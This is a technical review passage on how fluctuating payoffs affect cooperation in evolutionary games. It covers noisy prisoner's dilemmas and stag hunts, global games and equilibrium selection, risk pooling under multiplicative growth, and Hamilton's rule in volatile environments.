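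### The prisoner's dilemma with proportional noise

Wang and colleagues mostly study noise that is proportional to the payoffs, so that each σ is *k* times the corresponding average payoff. In their main example of a dilemma, a cooperator gets 1 from a cooperator and −1 from a defector, while a defector gets 8 and 0. Defectors earn 1 + 6*x* more than cooperators. The cooperators' share therefore grows if

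k²(1 + 6x)(1/2 − x) > 1.

The product of the two brackets is 1/2 when *x* is close to zero. It rises to a maximum of 2/3 at *x* = 1/6 and falls to zero at *x* = 1/2. This gives three cases:

- If *k* is below √1.5, or about 1.22, the condition never holds and defectors take over.
- If *k* is between 1.22 and √2, or about 1.41, the outcome depends on the start. At *k* = 1.3, cooperators die out if fewer than about 5.5% of the population cooperate at the start. Otherwise their share settles at about 28%.
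- If *k* is above 1.41, cooperators can invade from any starting share, and the two types always coexist.

The cooperators' share never settles at one half or more, however strong the noise is. In a prisoner's dilemma, π_C − π_D is always negative, and the noise term is zero or negative when the share is one half or more, so the share must fall there. This holds for any pattern of noise in the equation, whether or not it is proportional to the payoffs. In the aggregate-shock model, however, defectors can disappear if their payoff is volatile enough.

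The limit of one half applies to large populations. In a small population, chance also affects births and deaths, and Wang and colleagues show that this randomness, combined with fluctuating payoffs, can make cooperators the majority in the long run. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, weak selection and rare mutations, this happens if the payoff for mutual defection is the only one that varies and its rescaled variance is above 18. Proportional noise does not produce a cooperative majority in this game, because it makes payoffs against cooperators vary more than payoffs against defectors.

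The noise also has to be very large. At the selection strength of 0.1 that Wang and colleagues use in their simulations, a *k* of 1.22 means a standard deviation almost four times the average payoff. The signs of all the payoffs are then reversed about 40% of the time, which makes cooperation the better choice during those periods. Weaker selection requires even larger fluctuations. With strong selection, noise about as large as the payoffs can be enough.

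### The stag hunt with proportional noise

In our stag hunt, stag hunters earn 4*x* − 3 more than hare hunters. With proportional noise, the bracket in the equation becomes

(4x − 3) [1 + k²(4x − 3)(1/2 − x)].

The first factor is zero at *x* = 3/4, so the tipping share doesn't move at any level of noise. At that share, both kinds of hunter have the same average payoff, and the shock changes their payoffs by the same amount.

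The two equilibria are less robust. Near all-hare, the bracket is −3(1 − 1.5*k*²), which becomes positive when *k* exceeds √(2/3), or about 0.82, so stag hunters can invade. Near all-stag, the bracket is 1 − *k*²/2, which becomes negative when *k* exceeds about 1.41, so hare hunters can invade. All-hare loses stability first as *k* rises because the payoff difference and its noise are both three times as large there.

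The next table shows the shares of cooperators or stag hunters at which a large population can settle:

| Noise level *k* | Dilemma with 8, 1, 0 and −1 | Dilemma with 5, 3, 1 and 0 | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% or 100% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 11% or 100% |
| 1.3 | 0% or 28% | 0% | 22% or 100% |
| 2 | 43% | 31% | 35% or 90% |

Noise thus brings some stag hunting into a population that would otherwise only hunt hare, but never enough to pass the tipping share of 75%. A population that starts below that share ends up with at most half its members hunting stag, and one that starts above it stays above it. When *k* is above 1.41, the stag hunt has two stable mixtures and no stable pure state, which is again impossible without noise.

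### Why noise in the hare payoff has opposite effects

Now suppose only the hare payoff varies, with variance *v* in the rescaled units. The bracket in Wang and colleagues' equation becomes

4x − 3 + (1/2 − x)v.

Near all-stag this is 1 − *v*/2, so stag stops being an equilibrium when *v* reaches 2. In the aggregate-shock model, noise in the hare payoff helps stag instead. The table compares the two models. It also includes a version of Wang and colleagues' model in which fitness is 1 + *s* × payoff instead of an exponential:

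| Variance of the hare payoff | Aggregate shocks to reproduction | One birth per shock, linear fitness | One birth per shock, exponential fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | tipping share 75% | tipping share 75% | tipping share 75% |
| 1 | tipping share 62.5% | tipping share 67% | tipping share 83% |
| 2 | tipping share 50% | tipping share 50% | all-hare |
| 3 | tipping share 37.5% | all-stag | all-hare |
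| 8 | all-stag | all-stag | 25% hunt stag |

The difference arises partly because fitness is an exponential function of payoff. The curve gets steeper as payoffs rise, so a rise in payoff adds more to fitness than an equal fall takes away. Hare hunters with volatile payoffs therefore have a higher average fitness than hare hunters with a steady payoff of 3. In the rescaled units, the gain amounts to half the variance. With linear fitness this gain disappears, and noise in the hare payoff helps stag hunters whatever their share of the population.

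The updating rule also matters. In the Moran process, individuals compete for each birth, so their success depends on their fitness relative to the rest of the population. When almost everyone hunts hare, a good shock to the hare payoff helps nearly all competitors equally, while a bad one makes the few stag hunters more likely to reproduce. This lowers the hare hunters' expected relative fitness by the full variance, which outweighs the half variance they gain from the exponential. When almost everyone hunts stag, the few hare hunters hardly affect the population's average fitness, so they keep the whole gain. The fluctuations therefore favor the rarer strategy by half the variance in both cases.

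Other updating rules can remove the effect. Under pairwise comparison, one person compares payoffs with another and copies the other's strategy with a probability that depends on the difference. Good and bad shocks then cancel out, and Wang and colleagues find that noise has no effect on the dynamics.

How often the environment changes matters just as much. In the model, a new shock arrives before every birth, so in a large population thousands of shocks average out within a generation. Suppose instead that a whole generation reproduces under each shock, still with exponential fitness. The ratio of stag hunters to hare hunters is then multiplied each generation by exp(*s* × payoff difference), so its logarithm changes by *s* times the payoff difference, and the noise in that difference averages to zero over time. Both all-stag and all-hare would then stay stable however volatile hare was.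 When shocks hit everyone's growth at once and the payoff itself is the growth rate, volatility lowers long-run growth by half the variance, as usual.

Wang and colleagues also study environments in which conditions persist over time. Their results hold as long as conditions last much less than a generation. If conditions change much more slowly than the population does, the population adapts to the current game. Under proportional noise, a sufficiently bad shock reverses the sign of every payoff. In a prisoner's dilemma, this makes cooperation the dominant strategy, so the population spends time near all-cooperate as well as near all-defect. In a stag hunt, the reversal produces a stable mix of the two strategies at the old tipping share, which becomes a third place where the population tends to stay.

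For animals that breed once a year and all face the same weather, it seems more natural to have each shock affect a whole generation and to measure payoffs in surviving offspring. Volatility then hurts the strategy with the volatile payoffs. Wang and colleagues' version fits better if people copy each other one at a time while conditions change quickly. Even then, the result for hare depends on using an exponential function to convert payoffs to fitness, which modellers choose largely because it keeps fitness positive.

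### Random payoffs on islands

In *Evolutionary game with stochastic payoffs in a finite island model*, Kroumi and Lessard (2023) model a population spread over many islands, where individuals interact only with others born on the same island. An individual's chance of survival is proportional to 1 plus its payoff. In every generation, each of the game's four payoffs receives its own independent shock, which is the same for everyone on every island. Occasionally an island's population dies out and migrants from the other islands replace it.

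Kroumi and Lessard compare the fixation probabilities of a single cooperator and a single defector. If islands die out so often that the population is in effect well mixed, and selection is weak, cooperators have the better chance when

a + b − c − d + (σ_d² − σ_a²)/2 + (σ_c² − σ_b²)/6 > 0.

Here σ_a² is the variance of the payoff *a*, and likewise for *b*, *c* and *d*. All means and variances are scaled by population size. Without noise, the condition is *a* + *b* > *c* + *d*, the same as for risk dominance. Variance in either of the defectors' payoffs makes the condition easier to meet, and variance in the cooperators' payoffs makes it harder. This agrees with the aggregate-shock model.

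In our stag hunt, *a* + *b* − *c* − *d* is −2. If both hare payoffs have the same variance and the stag payoffs are constant, stag has the better chance when that variance is above 3. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the corresponding figure for defectors is 4.5. (Weak selection requires all these payoffs and variances to be small, but scaling them down together leaves the comparison unchanged.)

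Dividing the population into islands changes the two thresholds surprisingly little. When islands rarely die out, most interactions are between relatives, yet the thresholds rise only to about 3.3 and 4.9.

Whether this helps cooperation in practice depends on whose payoffs vary more. Kroumi and Lessard expect defectors' payoffs to be less certain, because defectors are more isolated and may face punishment. That is plausible for some dilemmas, but Kroumi and Lessard offer no measurements.

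### Noise that differs from place to place

In all the models so far, everyone faces the same shock. Kim, Son and Park (2026), in *Effects of spatial environmental noise on evolution of cooperation*, vary conditions between places instead. Cooperators and defectors live on a line of sites, some of them empty. A cooperator pays a cost *c* to give each neighbour a benefit of 1. An individual with payoff *p* at a site of quality *A* dies with probability

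1 / (1 + A eᵖ),

and neighbours' offspring fill the empty sites. Clusters of cooperators grow faster than clusters of defectors, so cooperators gain when deaths open up gaps between the two.

When the quality of each site changed at random at every step, cooperators dominated under a wider range of conditions, but the population also died out under a wider range. When each site kept the same random quality throughout, the boundary between cooperation and defection hardly moved.

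Volatility alone doesn't explain this result, because the average death rate rises even though the average quality stays roughly the same. A defector with no cooperating neighbours has a 53% chance of dying when the quality is 0.9, but an average chance of 57% when the quality is equally likely to be 0.4 or 1.4. Kim and colleagues show that noise raises the average death rate for every type of individual. More volatile conditions are therefore also harsher in this model, and earlier work on the same model had already found that cooperators can survive in harsh environments where defectors die out.

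### Noise in a shared resource

*Fluctuating resource availability stabilizes coexistence beyond the oscillatory tragedy of the commons* (Chen, Guan and Wu, 2026) applies Wang and colleagues' equation to a population whose game depends on how much its members have cooperated in the past. Cooperators restore a shared resource and defectors use it up. When the resource is abundant, individuals play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. When it is scarce, the payoffs of the two strategies are swapped, so cooperating gives the higher payoff.

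Without noise, this system cycles. Defectors spread while the resource is plentiful and deplete it, cooperators then spread and restore it, and defectors return. Noise in the amount of resource available at a given moment averages to zero, but it pulls the population towards an even mix, which counteracts the swings in both directions. If cooperators restore the resource as fast as defectors deplete it, any amount of noise makes the cycles die down, and the population settles at 50% cooperators. Simulations with 40,000 individuals also showed smaller swings as the noise increased.

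Chen and colleagues also consider a harder case, in which the payoff for mutual defection is 2 instead of 1 when the resource is abundant. The cycles then grow until the population swings between almost all cooperators and almost all defectors, and the resource is close to exhaustion for part of the time. At a selection strength of 0.1, noise stabilises coexistence only if its standard deviation exceeds about 0.68, on a scale where the resource runs from 0 to 1. With noise that strong, the amount available is below zero or above the maximum almost half of the time. The model allows such values, but it is hard to say what they would mean for a fishery or a pasture. In the first case, a standard deviation of 0.2 is enough to damp the cycles, and near the stable mix the amount available is then out of range only about 1% of the time.

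## Which equilibrium is played when people foresee that payoffs will change?

In the models so far, people inherit a strategy, copy someone else or respond to what others are doing now. *Fast Equilibrium Selection by Rational Players Living in a Changing World* (Burdzy, Frankel and Pauzner, 2001) instead models rational players who know that payoffs will keep changing. These players must play the risk-dominant equilibrium, even when they can see that another equilibrium would give all of them higher payoffs.

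### Rational players and a moving payoff

The players form a large population and meet in random pairs. Each player can change their action only at random times, which come *k* times per year on average, so they keep each choice for an average of 1/*k* years. They all see the current payoffs and the share of people playing each action, and they discount future payoffs at a rate *r*. The payoffs depend on a number *B* that follows a random walk, moving up or down in small, unpredictable steps.

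In Burdzy and colleagues' example, the two actions are called R and L, and the player who chooses the row gets:

| | Other plays R | Other plays L |
|---|---|---|
| **Play R** | 3 + *B* | 2 + *B* |
| **Play L** | 0 | 4 |

When *B* is 0, L is the cooperative action, since all-L pays everyone 4 and all-R pays everyone 3. If a share *p* of the population plays R, then R pays 2 + *B* + *p* on average and L pays 4(1 − *p*). The two are equal when

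p = (2 − B)/5,

which is 40% at *B* = 0. Since this is below one half, all-R is risk-dominant.

The paper's first theorem is that, in the limit as chances to change action become very frequent, players must choose R whenever *B* is above −0.5 and L whenever it is below, whatever the rest of the population is playing. Since *p* equals one half at *B* = −0.5, this means they play the risk-dominant action. Burdzy and colleagues prove this by repeatedly ruling out choices that no rational player would make, given the choices already ruled out. Every Nash equilibrium survives this procedure, so there is no other equilibrium in this limit.

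| Value of *B* | Payoff-dominant | Risk-dominant | What players do |
|---|---|---|---|
| below −3 | L is the only equilibrium | L is the only equilibrium | L |
| −3 to −0.5 | L | L | L |
| −0.5 to 1 | L | R | R |
| 1 to 2 | R | R | R |
| above 2 | R is the only equilibrium | R is the only equilibrium | R |

Between −0.5 and 1, players abandon the payoff-dominant equilibrium. The loss is largest just above −0.5, where they give up a payoff of 4 for one of about 2.5.

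They also do so quickly, whereas selection by rare mutations can take longer than the age of the universe. When *B* crosses −0.5 and stays on the other side, everyone switches at the first chance, and 95% have switched after three times the average wait for a chance.

The theorem's most important condition is that *B* must be able to reach values at which R is dominant (above 2 in the example) and values at which L is dominant (below −3), even if this is likely only in the distant future. A higher *B* must also favour R against either action, and each action must become more attractive as more people play it. Finally, payoffs must change so often that hardly any players choose at exactly the same payoffs. Otherwise, a large group choosing at the same moment could coordinate on either action.

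### How the contagion works

Suppose everyone plays L and *B* is 1.99. If *B* were constant, they could all stay with L, which gives a payoff of 4, against 3.99 for R. But *B* will probably rise above 2 before a player's next chance to switch, and others will then start to play R. Anyone still playing L gets 0 against them, so R is already the better choice at 1.99. Since all players can work this out, they know that others will play R at 1.99, which makes R the better choice at 1.98, and so on. Similar reasoning for L starts at −3 and works upwards.

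Frankel and Pauzner (2000), in *Resolving Indeterminacy in Dynamic Settings*, describe the same chain for workers choosing between manufacturing and cottage production. If everyone would leave manufacturing with oil at $1,000 a barrel, they will also leave at $999, then at $998, and eventually at far lower prices. The argument holds even if oil never comes near $1,000 while today's workers are committed to their choice.

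How far the chains reach depends on whom a player expects to meet before the next chance to switch. In any meeting, either player is equally likely to have chosen first, so on average half of a player's opponents chose earlier and half choose later. Suppose players are known to choose R whenever *B* is above some value, and *B* is now at that value while everyone still plays L. The opponents who chose earlier all play L. *B* is equally likely to go up or down, so about half of those who choose later play R. The player therefore expects a quarter of all opponents to play R, so R is worthwhile only if (2 − *B*)/5 is below one quarter, that is, if *B* is above 0.75. The chain from the other side stops at −1.75. This simple version of the argument does not determine what players choose between those values, including at *B* = 0.

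To close the gap, Burdzy and colleagues let the dividing line between R and L depend slightly on *X*, the share of people who already play R, so that a slightly lower *B* is enough for players to choose R when *X* is higher. The population leaves such a line almost at once and heads toward all-R or all-L. If *B* rises a little, players start switching to R, which increases *X* and takes the population further from the line. If *B* falls a little, players start switching to L, which reduces *X* and also takes the population further from the line.

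The chance of each direction depends on how fast the population moves once it has left the line. It moves towards R at a speed proportional to 1 − *X*, the share of people who can still switch to R, and towards L at a speed proportional to *X*. The faster it moves away, the less likely a small reversal in *B* is to bring it back. Burdzy and colleagues show that the chance of going to all-R is 1 − *X*. A player on the line therefore expects the share of opponents playing R to be

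½X + ½(1 − X) = ½.

For example, if 10% of the population plays R, then 10% of the earlier choosers play R, but there is a 90% chance that the later ones will. These two percentages always average to 50%. A player on the line is therefore indifferent only if R and L are equally good against an even split, which is true at *B* = −0.5. If the chain from above stopped at any higher value, players there would strictly prefer R, and the chain would continue.

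The result doesn't require everyone to be identical. Burdzy and colleagues find the same dividing line when people playing one action get chances to switch more often than people playing the other, and nearly the same line when most people have very similar tastes.

### Slightly different views of the same game

Contagion can occur even when payoffs don't change. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) studies two players who play only once, but who each see the payoffs with a small private error. In the usual stag hunt, but with a hare of uncertain value, anyone who sees a value above 4 hunts hare, whatever the other player does.

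Now suppose that hunters are known to choose hare whenever they see a value above some cutoff. A hunter who sees exactly the cutoff thinks the other is equally likely to have seen more or less, and so expects the other to hunt hare at least half of the time. The expected payoff from stag is then at most 2. If the cutoff is above 2, hare is therefore better at the cutoff and slightly below it, so the cutoff moves down until it reaches 2. Similarly, hunters who see a value below 0 choose stag, and the same reasoning moves this second cutoff up to 2. The hunters thus choose stag if they see a value below 2 and hare if they see one above 2, which is again the risk-dominant action. With a hare worth 3, they hunt hare, even though both know that hunting the stag together would give them more.

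This argument can fail if players also share public information. Guimaraes, Machado and Pereira (2020), in *Dynamic coordination with timing frictions*, explain that players can infer from a public signal what others are likely to believe, and this can restore both equilibria unless private signals are sufficiently more accurate. In Burdzy and colleagues' model, all information is public, but the contagion still works because people locked into their actions chose them under earlier payoffs.

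The two methods also agree when payoffs depend on the actions of a larger group. Frankel and Pauzner show that if people can switch very often, they choose the action that pays more on average when every share of people choosing it, from 0 to 1, is equally likely. In the earlier stag hunt that needs all ten members of a group, stag's payoff of 4*x*⁹ averages 0.4 over all shares, less than hare's 1. Everyone therefore hunts hare, as under mutation counting but not under rare aggregate shocks. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner prove that with more than two actions, small private errors still lead to a single outcome, but that outcome can depend on how the errors are distributed.

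### What patience does

Suppose the hare is worth 3 and payoffs never change. If everyone hunts stag, could they all switch to hare merely because they expect each other to? If everyone who gets the chance switches, the share of hare hunters after a time *t* is 1 − e^(−*kt*). A hunter choosing now gives payoffs at time *t* a weight proportional to e^(−(*r* + *k*)*t*), because of discounting and because another chance to switch may have come by then. With these weights, the average share of hare hunters is

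k / (r + 2k).

Hare is the better choice if this is above one quarter, that is, when *r* is below 2*k*. Sufficiently patient stag hunters can therefore all switch to hare because they expect each other to. The reverse can't happen, because if everyone hunts hare and expects a switch to stag, the average share of stag hunters is at most one half, and stag needs three quarters.

In *An Approach to Equilibrium Selection*, Matsui and Matsuyama (1991) use this difference to choose between equilibria. They call an equilibrium globally accessible if correct expectations can lead the population to it from any starting point, and absorbing if no correct expectations can lead a nearby population away from it. When *r* is very small relative to *k*, only the risk-dominant equilibrium has both properties. In *Monotone methods for equilibrium selection under perfect foresight dynamics*, Oyama, Takahashi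 and Hofbauer (2008) call the ratio *r*/*k* the degree of friction, which patience and frequent chances to switch both reduce.

But without shocks, patient stag hunters who trust each other can also go on hunting stag forever. Even tiny shocks remove this possibility. Burdzy and colleagues' second theorem keeps *k* fixed and lets the shocks become very small. If a share *y* of the population hunts hare, players must choose hare when

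(ry + k) / (r + 2k) > 1/4,

and stag when the left-hand side is below 1/4. At *y* = 0 the left-hand side is the same *k*/(*r* + 2*k*) as before. When *r* is below 2*k*, the switch from all-stag to all-hare was merely possible without shocks, and with them it is certain.

If people get an average of one chance a year to switch, all-stag survives only if they value a payoff a year from now at less than 14% of the same payoff today. With *r* equal to 6*k*, they keep hunting stag as long as fewer than a sixth of the population hunts hare. Two populations facing the same payoffs can then go to different equilibria depending on where they start. Frankel and Pauzner show that this also happens with larger shocks, but that current payoffs and population shares always determine what people do, which rules out self-fulfilling prophecies.

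Impatience can preserve stag hunting in this way but cannot establish it in a population of hare hunters. Even when players are extremely impatient, stag hunting spreads only if more than 75% of them already hunt stag, the same threshold as under the replicator equation. If the hare is worth only 1, so that stag is risk-dominant, patience instead makes a population of hare hunters switch to stag.

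Foresight also favors the risk-dominant equilibrium in other models with fixed payoffs. Blume (1995), in *Evolutionary Equilibrium with Forward-Looking Players*, studies a finite population whose members sometimes make mistakes. If players are patient enough, the risk-dominant equilibrium's basin of attraction grows to include every state, at least when players follow a simple threshold rule. Matsui and Oyama (2002), in *Rationalizable Foresight Dynamics*, drop the assumption that people predict the future correctly and require only that their beliefs be consistent with everyone being rational. The risk-dominant equilibrium is still part of a stable set of outcomes, while the stability of the other equilibrium depends on how much people discount the future.

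### When volatility brings cooperation

If chances to switch are frequent, people cooperate only while cooperation is risk-dominant at the current payoffs. Suppose the hare's value is normally distributed around 3 with a standard deviation of 1. Hunters go after the stag whenever the hare is worth less than 2, which is about 16% of the time. With a standard deviation of 2, they do so about 31% of the time, and the share stays below 50% however large the standard deviation is. If the hare is worth 1 on average, they give up the stag about 16% of the time with a standard deviation of 1 and 31% with a standard deviation of 2. More volatility therefore increases cooperation when hare is usually risk-dominant and reduces it when stag usually is.

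A random walk would eventually spend most of its time at extreme values, where one action is dominant. Burdzy and colleagues therefore think their results may be more interesting for payoffs that tend to return to an average, as in this example. In *Shocks and Business Cycles*, Frankel and Burdzy extend the theory to such payoffs and to seasonal ones, and show that an economy can move between expansion and recession without any large shock.

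Shocks can be bounded as long as they can still make either action dominant. If they can't, the contagion may never start. For example, if a hare is always worth between 1 and 3.5, neither action is ever dominant, and both all-stag and all-hare can last forever.

It is also possible for only one of the two chains to start. If it is the one that leads to hare, volatility can end cooperation but cannot restore it. Stag is dominant only when the hare is worth less than nothing, perhaps because hares carry a disease, whereas hare is dominant as soon as it is worth more than 4. Suppose the hare's value can rise above 4 but never falls below 0.5. Burdzy and colleagues prove that players must still choose an action whenever it is risk-dominant, provided that the hare's value can reach levels at which that action is dominant. Everyone must therefore hunt hare whenever it is worth more than 2. But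 when its value falls again, players need not return to the stag, because hunting stag pays almost nothing if nearly everyone hunts hare and expects that to continue.

Frankel and Pauzner explain that shocks that come too rarely can also stop the contagion. Just below the value at which others would choose R, everyone with a chance to switch chooses L while waiting for the next shock. By the time it comes, so many people may be playing L that the shock is too small to make anyone choose R.

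The argument also requires people to make complicated calculations, trust others to make them too, and agree on details such as how the shocks behave, as Frankel and Pauzner acknowledge. Each step away from the dominance regions adds another layer of reasoning about what others will do. People who trust each other's reasoning for only a few steps would be sure to play R at *B* = 1.99, but not at *B* = 0.

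## When does an unpredictable or harsh environment make helping others pay?

In the models so far, players respond to risk but can't change how much of it they face. People can change their risk by sharing food, and birds can do so by helping relatives raise their chicks. If one partner has a bad year while the other has a good one, sharing evens out their payoffs, and steadier payoffs compound faster. Helping can also benefit the helper where conditions are harsh but stable, if an individual can't get enough alone to survive.

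### Pooling and sharing

Take the earlier growth factors of 1.5 in a good year and 0.6 in a bad one, but let each player have their own good and bad years. Alone, each player still has a long-run growth factor of 0.949. Now suppose that two players put everything they own into a pool after each round and split it evenly. A quarter of the time both had a good year and the pool grows by 1.5. A quarter of the time both had a bad year and it shrinks to 0.6. In the other half of rounds they had one of each, and the pool grows by 1.05. The geometric mean is

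1.5^(1/4) × 1.05^(1/2) × 0.6^(1/4) ≈ 0.998.

With three players, the pool is multiplied by 1.5 (probability 1/8), 1.2 (3/8), 0.9 (3/8) or 0.6 (1/8), and the geometric mean rises to 1.016.

| Players in the pool | Long-run growth factor | Typical wealth after 100 rounds, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.949 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.998 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 1.016 | 4.8 |
| very many | 1.05 | 130 |

Peters uses this example in *For to withhold is to perish* to show that sharing can benefit players even if it creates nothing new. The average factor is 1.05 in every row, and the players are no more skilled or informed in a group than alone. They gain only because the pool is less volatile than one player's wealth.

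Peters and Adamou (2022), in *The ergodicity solution of the cooperation puzzle*, give the general formula. If wealth grows at an average rate μ with variance σ², a member of a pool of *N* players with independent luck has a long-run growth rate of

μ − σ²/(2N).

This is the half-variance penalty divided by the number of members. Adding a second member halves the penalty, and each further member reduces it by less.

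Pooling doesn't help against shocks that hit every member at once. In *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation* (2015), an earlier version of the paper, Peters and Adamou allowed the members' luck to be correlated, with correlation ρ. The pool's variance is then σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. With a correlation of one half, two members remove only a quarter of the variance by pooling, and no number of members can remove more than half. With a correlation of one, pooling doesn't reduce the variance at all.

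Pooling also adds very little if a player's wealth consists of many offspring whose fortunes are independent, because their luck already averages out. It helps when one random draw multiplies everything a player owns, as for a farmer whose whole crop grows in one valley.

### Who should join, and who gains by leaving

Members can also differ in how well they do on their own. Suppose one player's wealth grows by 15% a year on average, with a variance of 0.2, so that its long-run growth rate without sharing is 5%. By Peters and Adamou's formula, sharing with an equally volatile partner raises that rate if the partner's average growth is above 5%. The player therefore gains from sharing with a partner who averages 6%, even though that partner's wealth would shrink by 4% a year without sharing.

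Larger pools should be more selective about new members. A pool of ten players who average 15% growth gains from a new member only if that member averages more than 14%, because pooling among ten has already removed most of the variance. A player below that threshold would benefit from joining but leave the existing members worse off. *Evolution of cooperation in networked heterogeneous fluctuating environments* (2019) finds that when players share only with their neighbours in a network, whether cooperation is favoured depends on both the network and the players' individual growth rates and volatility.

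Leaving the pool of two is tempting when a player has just had a good round and the partner a bad one, because the player can keep 1.5 instead of accepting 1.05, which is 43% more. But wealth in the pool grows about 5% faster per round than wealth alone, so after about seven rounds a typical leaver is worse off than if they had stayed. The average wealth of leavers stays 43% higher forever, because average wealth is multiplied by 1.05 per round either way. Peters and Adamou call this average "an irrelevant fiction" for an individual, who has only one life.

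Leaving hurts only if the leaver then has to stay alone. If a player can find a new, equally wealthy partner every round, keep everything after a good year and share after a bad one, the player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 half of the time, 1.05 a quarter of the time and 0.6 a quarter of the time. The geometric mean is 1.09, which is higher than the growth factor of even an unlimited pool. Peters and Adamou do not model this kind of cheating, since their players cannot break the agreement.

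In *Stable cooperation emerges in stochastic multiplicative growth*, Fant, Mazzarisi and colleagues (2022) study players who can choose how much to share but can't change partners. Each player puts a fraction of their wealth into a pool every round, and the pool is split evenly. As long as both share something, neither can fall behind the other indefinitely, so both have the same long-run growth rate. That rate is highest when their wealth stays evenly divided. If one partner shares too little to keep it even, the other can compensate by sharing more. Fant and colleagues show that a player who cares only about their own long-run growth should always share more than their partner. Since this is true for both, they end up sharing everything.

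The more generous partner is usually the poorer of the two, but sharing less would leave it even poorer in the long run. A complete free-rider, who takes half of the pool and contributes nothing, soon owns nearly everything the pair had and is effectively alone from then on. With factors of 1.5 and 0.6, the free-rider is better off than it would be sharing fully for about 16 rounds.

Cheating by a smaller amount keeps a player ahead for longer. If the partner shares everything, a player who shares 90% instead of 100% is about 5% richer straight away. The pair's wealth is now slightly uneven, but this slows its growth by only about 0.01% per round, so the cheater stays ahead for nearly 400 rounds.

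Fant and colleagues find the same dependence on time when strategies evolve. They paired 100 individuals at random in each generation, and at every step multiplied each individual's wealth by either 2.5 or 0.4. Individuals then reproduced in proportion to their final wealth. Sharing almost disappeared when a generation had 20 steps and became nearly complete when it had 2,000.

Even with an unlimited horizon, players do not share fully if sharing has a cost. When the cost is a small fraction δ of the amount shared and luck is independent, the equilibrium sharing rate is about σ²/(4√δ), so quadrupling the cost halves the rate. Players also share less when good and bad spells persist. Correlated luck reduces the benefit of sharing, but if sharing is free, a player still does best by sharing more than their partner does.

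These results differ from the usual prisoner's dilemma because gains and losses multiply rather than add. In *Cooperation Evolution in Random Multiplicative Environments* (2008), unconditional cooperation is a normal outcome for self-interested players under these conditions. It doesn't require the memory, rewards or punishment that models with additive payoffs rely on.

It is less clear that people cooperate in order to share risk. In *Increased cooperation in stochastic social dilemmas*, Vesely and Wengström added risk to a laboratory game in which cooperation normally declines over time. Cooperation stopped declining whether players' risks were independent or correlated. If people had been trying to share risk, correlated risk should have had less effect than independent risk. There was, however, tentative evidence of risk sharing late in the game.

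### Helping relatives as insurance

Pooling works best when partners have good and bad years at different times, whereas the form of help that Kennedy, Higginson and colleagues (2018) study in *Altruism in a volatile world* works best when the whole population has good and bad years at the same time.

They start from Hamilton's rule, which says that a gene for helping spreads if *rB* > *C*. Here *C* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *B* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness, which is one half for full siblings. Field biologists usually measure *B* and *C* as changes in the average number of offspring. Kennedy and colleagues add changes in volatility:

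r(b_μ + v b_σ) > c_μ + v c_σ.

- b_μ is the increase in the recipient's average number of offspring, and c_μ is the decrease in the helper's.
- b_σ is the reduction in the volatility of the recipient's number of offspring, and c_σ is the increase in the volatility of the helper's. Both count only the variation that goes along with good and bad years for the population as a whole.
- *v* measures how much the environment fluctuates. It is the standard deviation of the population's average number of offspring, divided by its mean.

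In one of their examples, good and bad years are equally common. Individuals have four offspring in a good year and one in a bad year. A sibling that receives help has 1.5 more offspring in a bad year but 0.2 fewer in a good one, and the helper has 0.5 fewer offspring in either kind of year.

| | Good year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Population average without help | 4 | 1 |
| Effect on the sibling | −0.2 | +1.5 |
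| Effect on the helper | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Net effect, with the sibling's offspring counted at one half | −0.6 | +0.25 |
| Net effect as a share of the population average | −15% | +25% |

Helping loses an average of 0.175 offspring over the two years, so the usual version of Hamilton's rule predicts that it will not spread. But whether a gene spreads depends on how well its carriers do relative to the rest of the population. An extra offspring is worth four times as much in a bad year, when everyone else has one, as in a good year, when everyone else has four. Relative to the population, helping gains an average of 5%. The new rule also predicts that helping will spread. The sibling's average rises by 0.65, and its standard deviation falls by 0.85, from 1.5 to 0.65. Since *v* is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, the left-hand side is 0.5 × (0.65 + 0.6 × 0.85) = 0.58, which is more than the cost of 0.5.

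Helping can spread even if it doesn't raise the recipient's average. If it also doesn't affect the helper's volatility, the condition becomes *r* > c_μ/(*v* b_σ). When *v* is 0.6 and helping lowers the helper's average by 0.1 and the recipient's volatility by 0.5, relatedness must exceed one third, so selection favors helping full siblings but not half siblings. If *v* falls to 0.2, relatedness would have to exceed 1, which is impossible for ordinary relatives.

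Kennedy and colleagues give three conditions for this effect. First, the whole population must have good and bad years together, and helping must be able to reduce the difference between them. Second, relatedness must be high enough. Third, individuals must be unable to predict bad years, or unable to adjust to them, because otherwise it would be better to help only in bad years. In a version of the example where individuals recognise the kind of year 75% of the time and flexibility reduces their number of offspring by 0.1, those who always help outcompete the others. With perfect recognition, those who help only in bad years outcompete the others, unless flexibility causes a larger reduction.

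The effect also weakens as helping spreads. If everyone in the example helps, the population averages 3.3 offspring in good years and 2 in bad ones. Helping then loses 18% in a good year and gains only 12.5% in a bad one, so selection disfavors it. The loss and gain balance when about half of the population helps. Kennedy and colleagues also find such mixtures of helpers and non-helpers, although large swings in the share of helpers can eliminate one of the types.

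*v* can also be low from the start because offspring spread out over places with different weather, or because animals breed many times and live through both good and bad years. Kennedy and colleagues expect the strongest effects in social microbes, which have short generations, live among close relatives and can all face the same conditions at once. Microbes can also protect each other by building biofilms.

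Harshness affects this rule only through *v*. In an environment that is always equally bad, *v* is zero and the usual rule applies. But if the average falls while the standard deviation stays the same, *v* rises. With 3.5 offspring in good years and 0.5 in bad ones, *v* is 0.75 instead of 0.6.

### When a cheated partner dies

Individuals may also benefit from helping a partner they will need later. In *Survivor's dilemma*, Kayser and Lampert (2021) study a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the payoffs are chances of surviving each round, and evolutionary success depends on expected lifespan. A defector is safer in the current round, but the cheated partner may die and leave the defector to face later dangers alone. Defection can therefore harm the defector even if nobody remembers who cheated or decides to punish them.

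Suppose two cooperators each survive a round with a probability of 95%, and two defectors with 85%. If only one defects, the defector survives with 98% and the cooperator with 80%. A player whose partner has died survives with 70%. In each round, then, defecting is safer whatever the other does. The expected number of rounds survived is:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 10.9 | 3.9 |
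| **Defect** | 6.7 | 4.1 |

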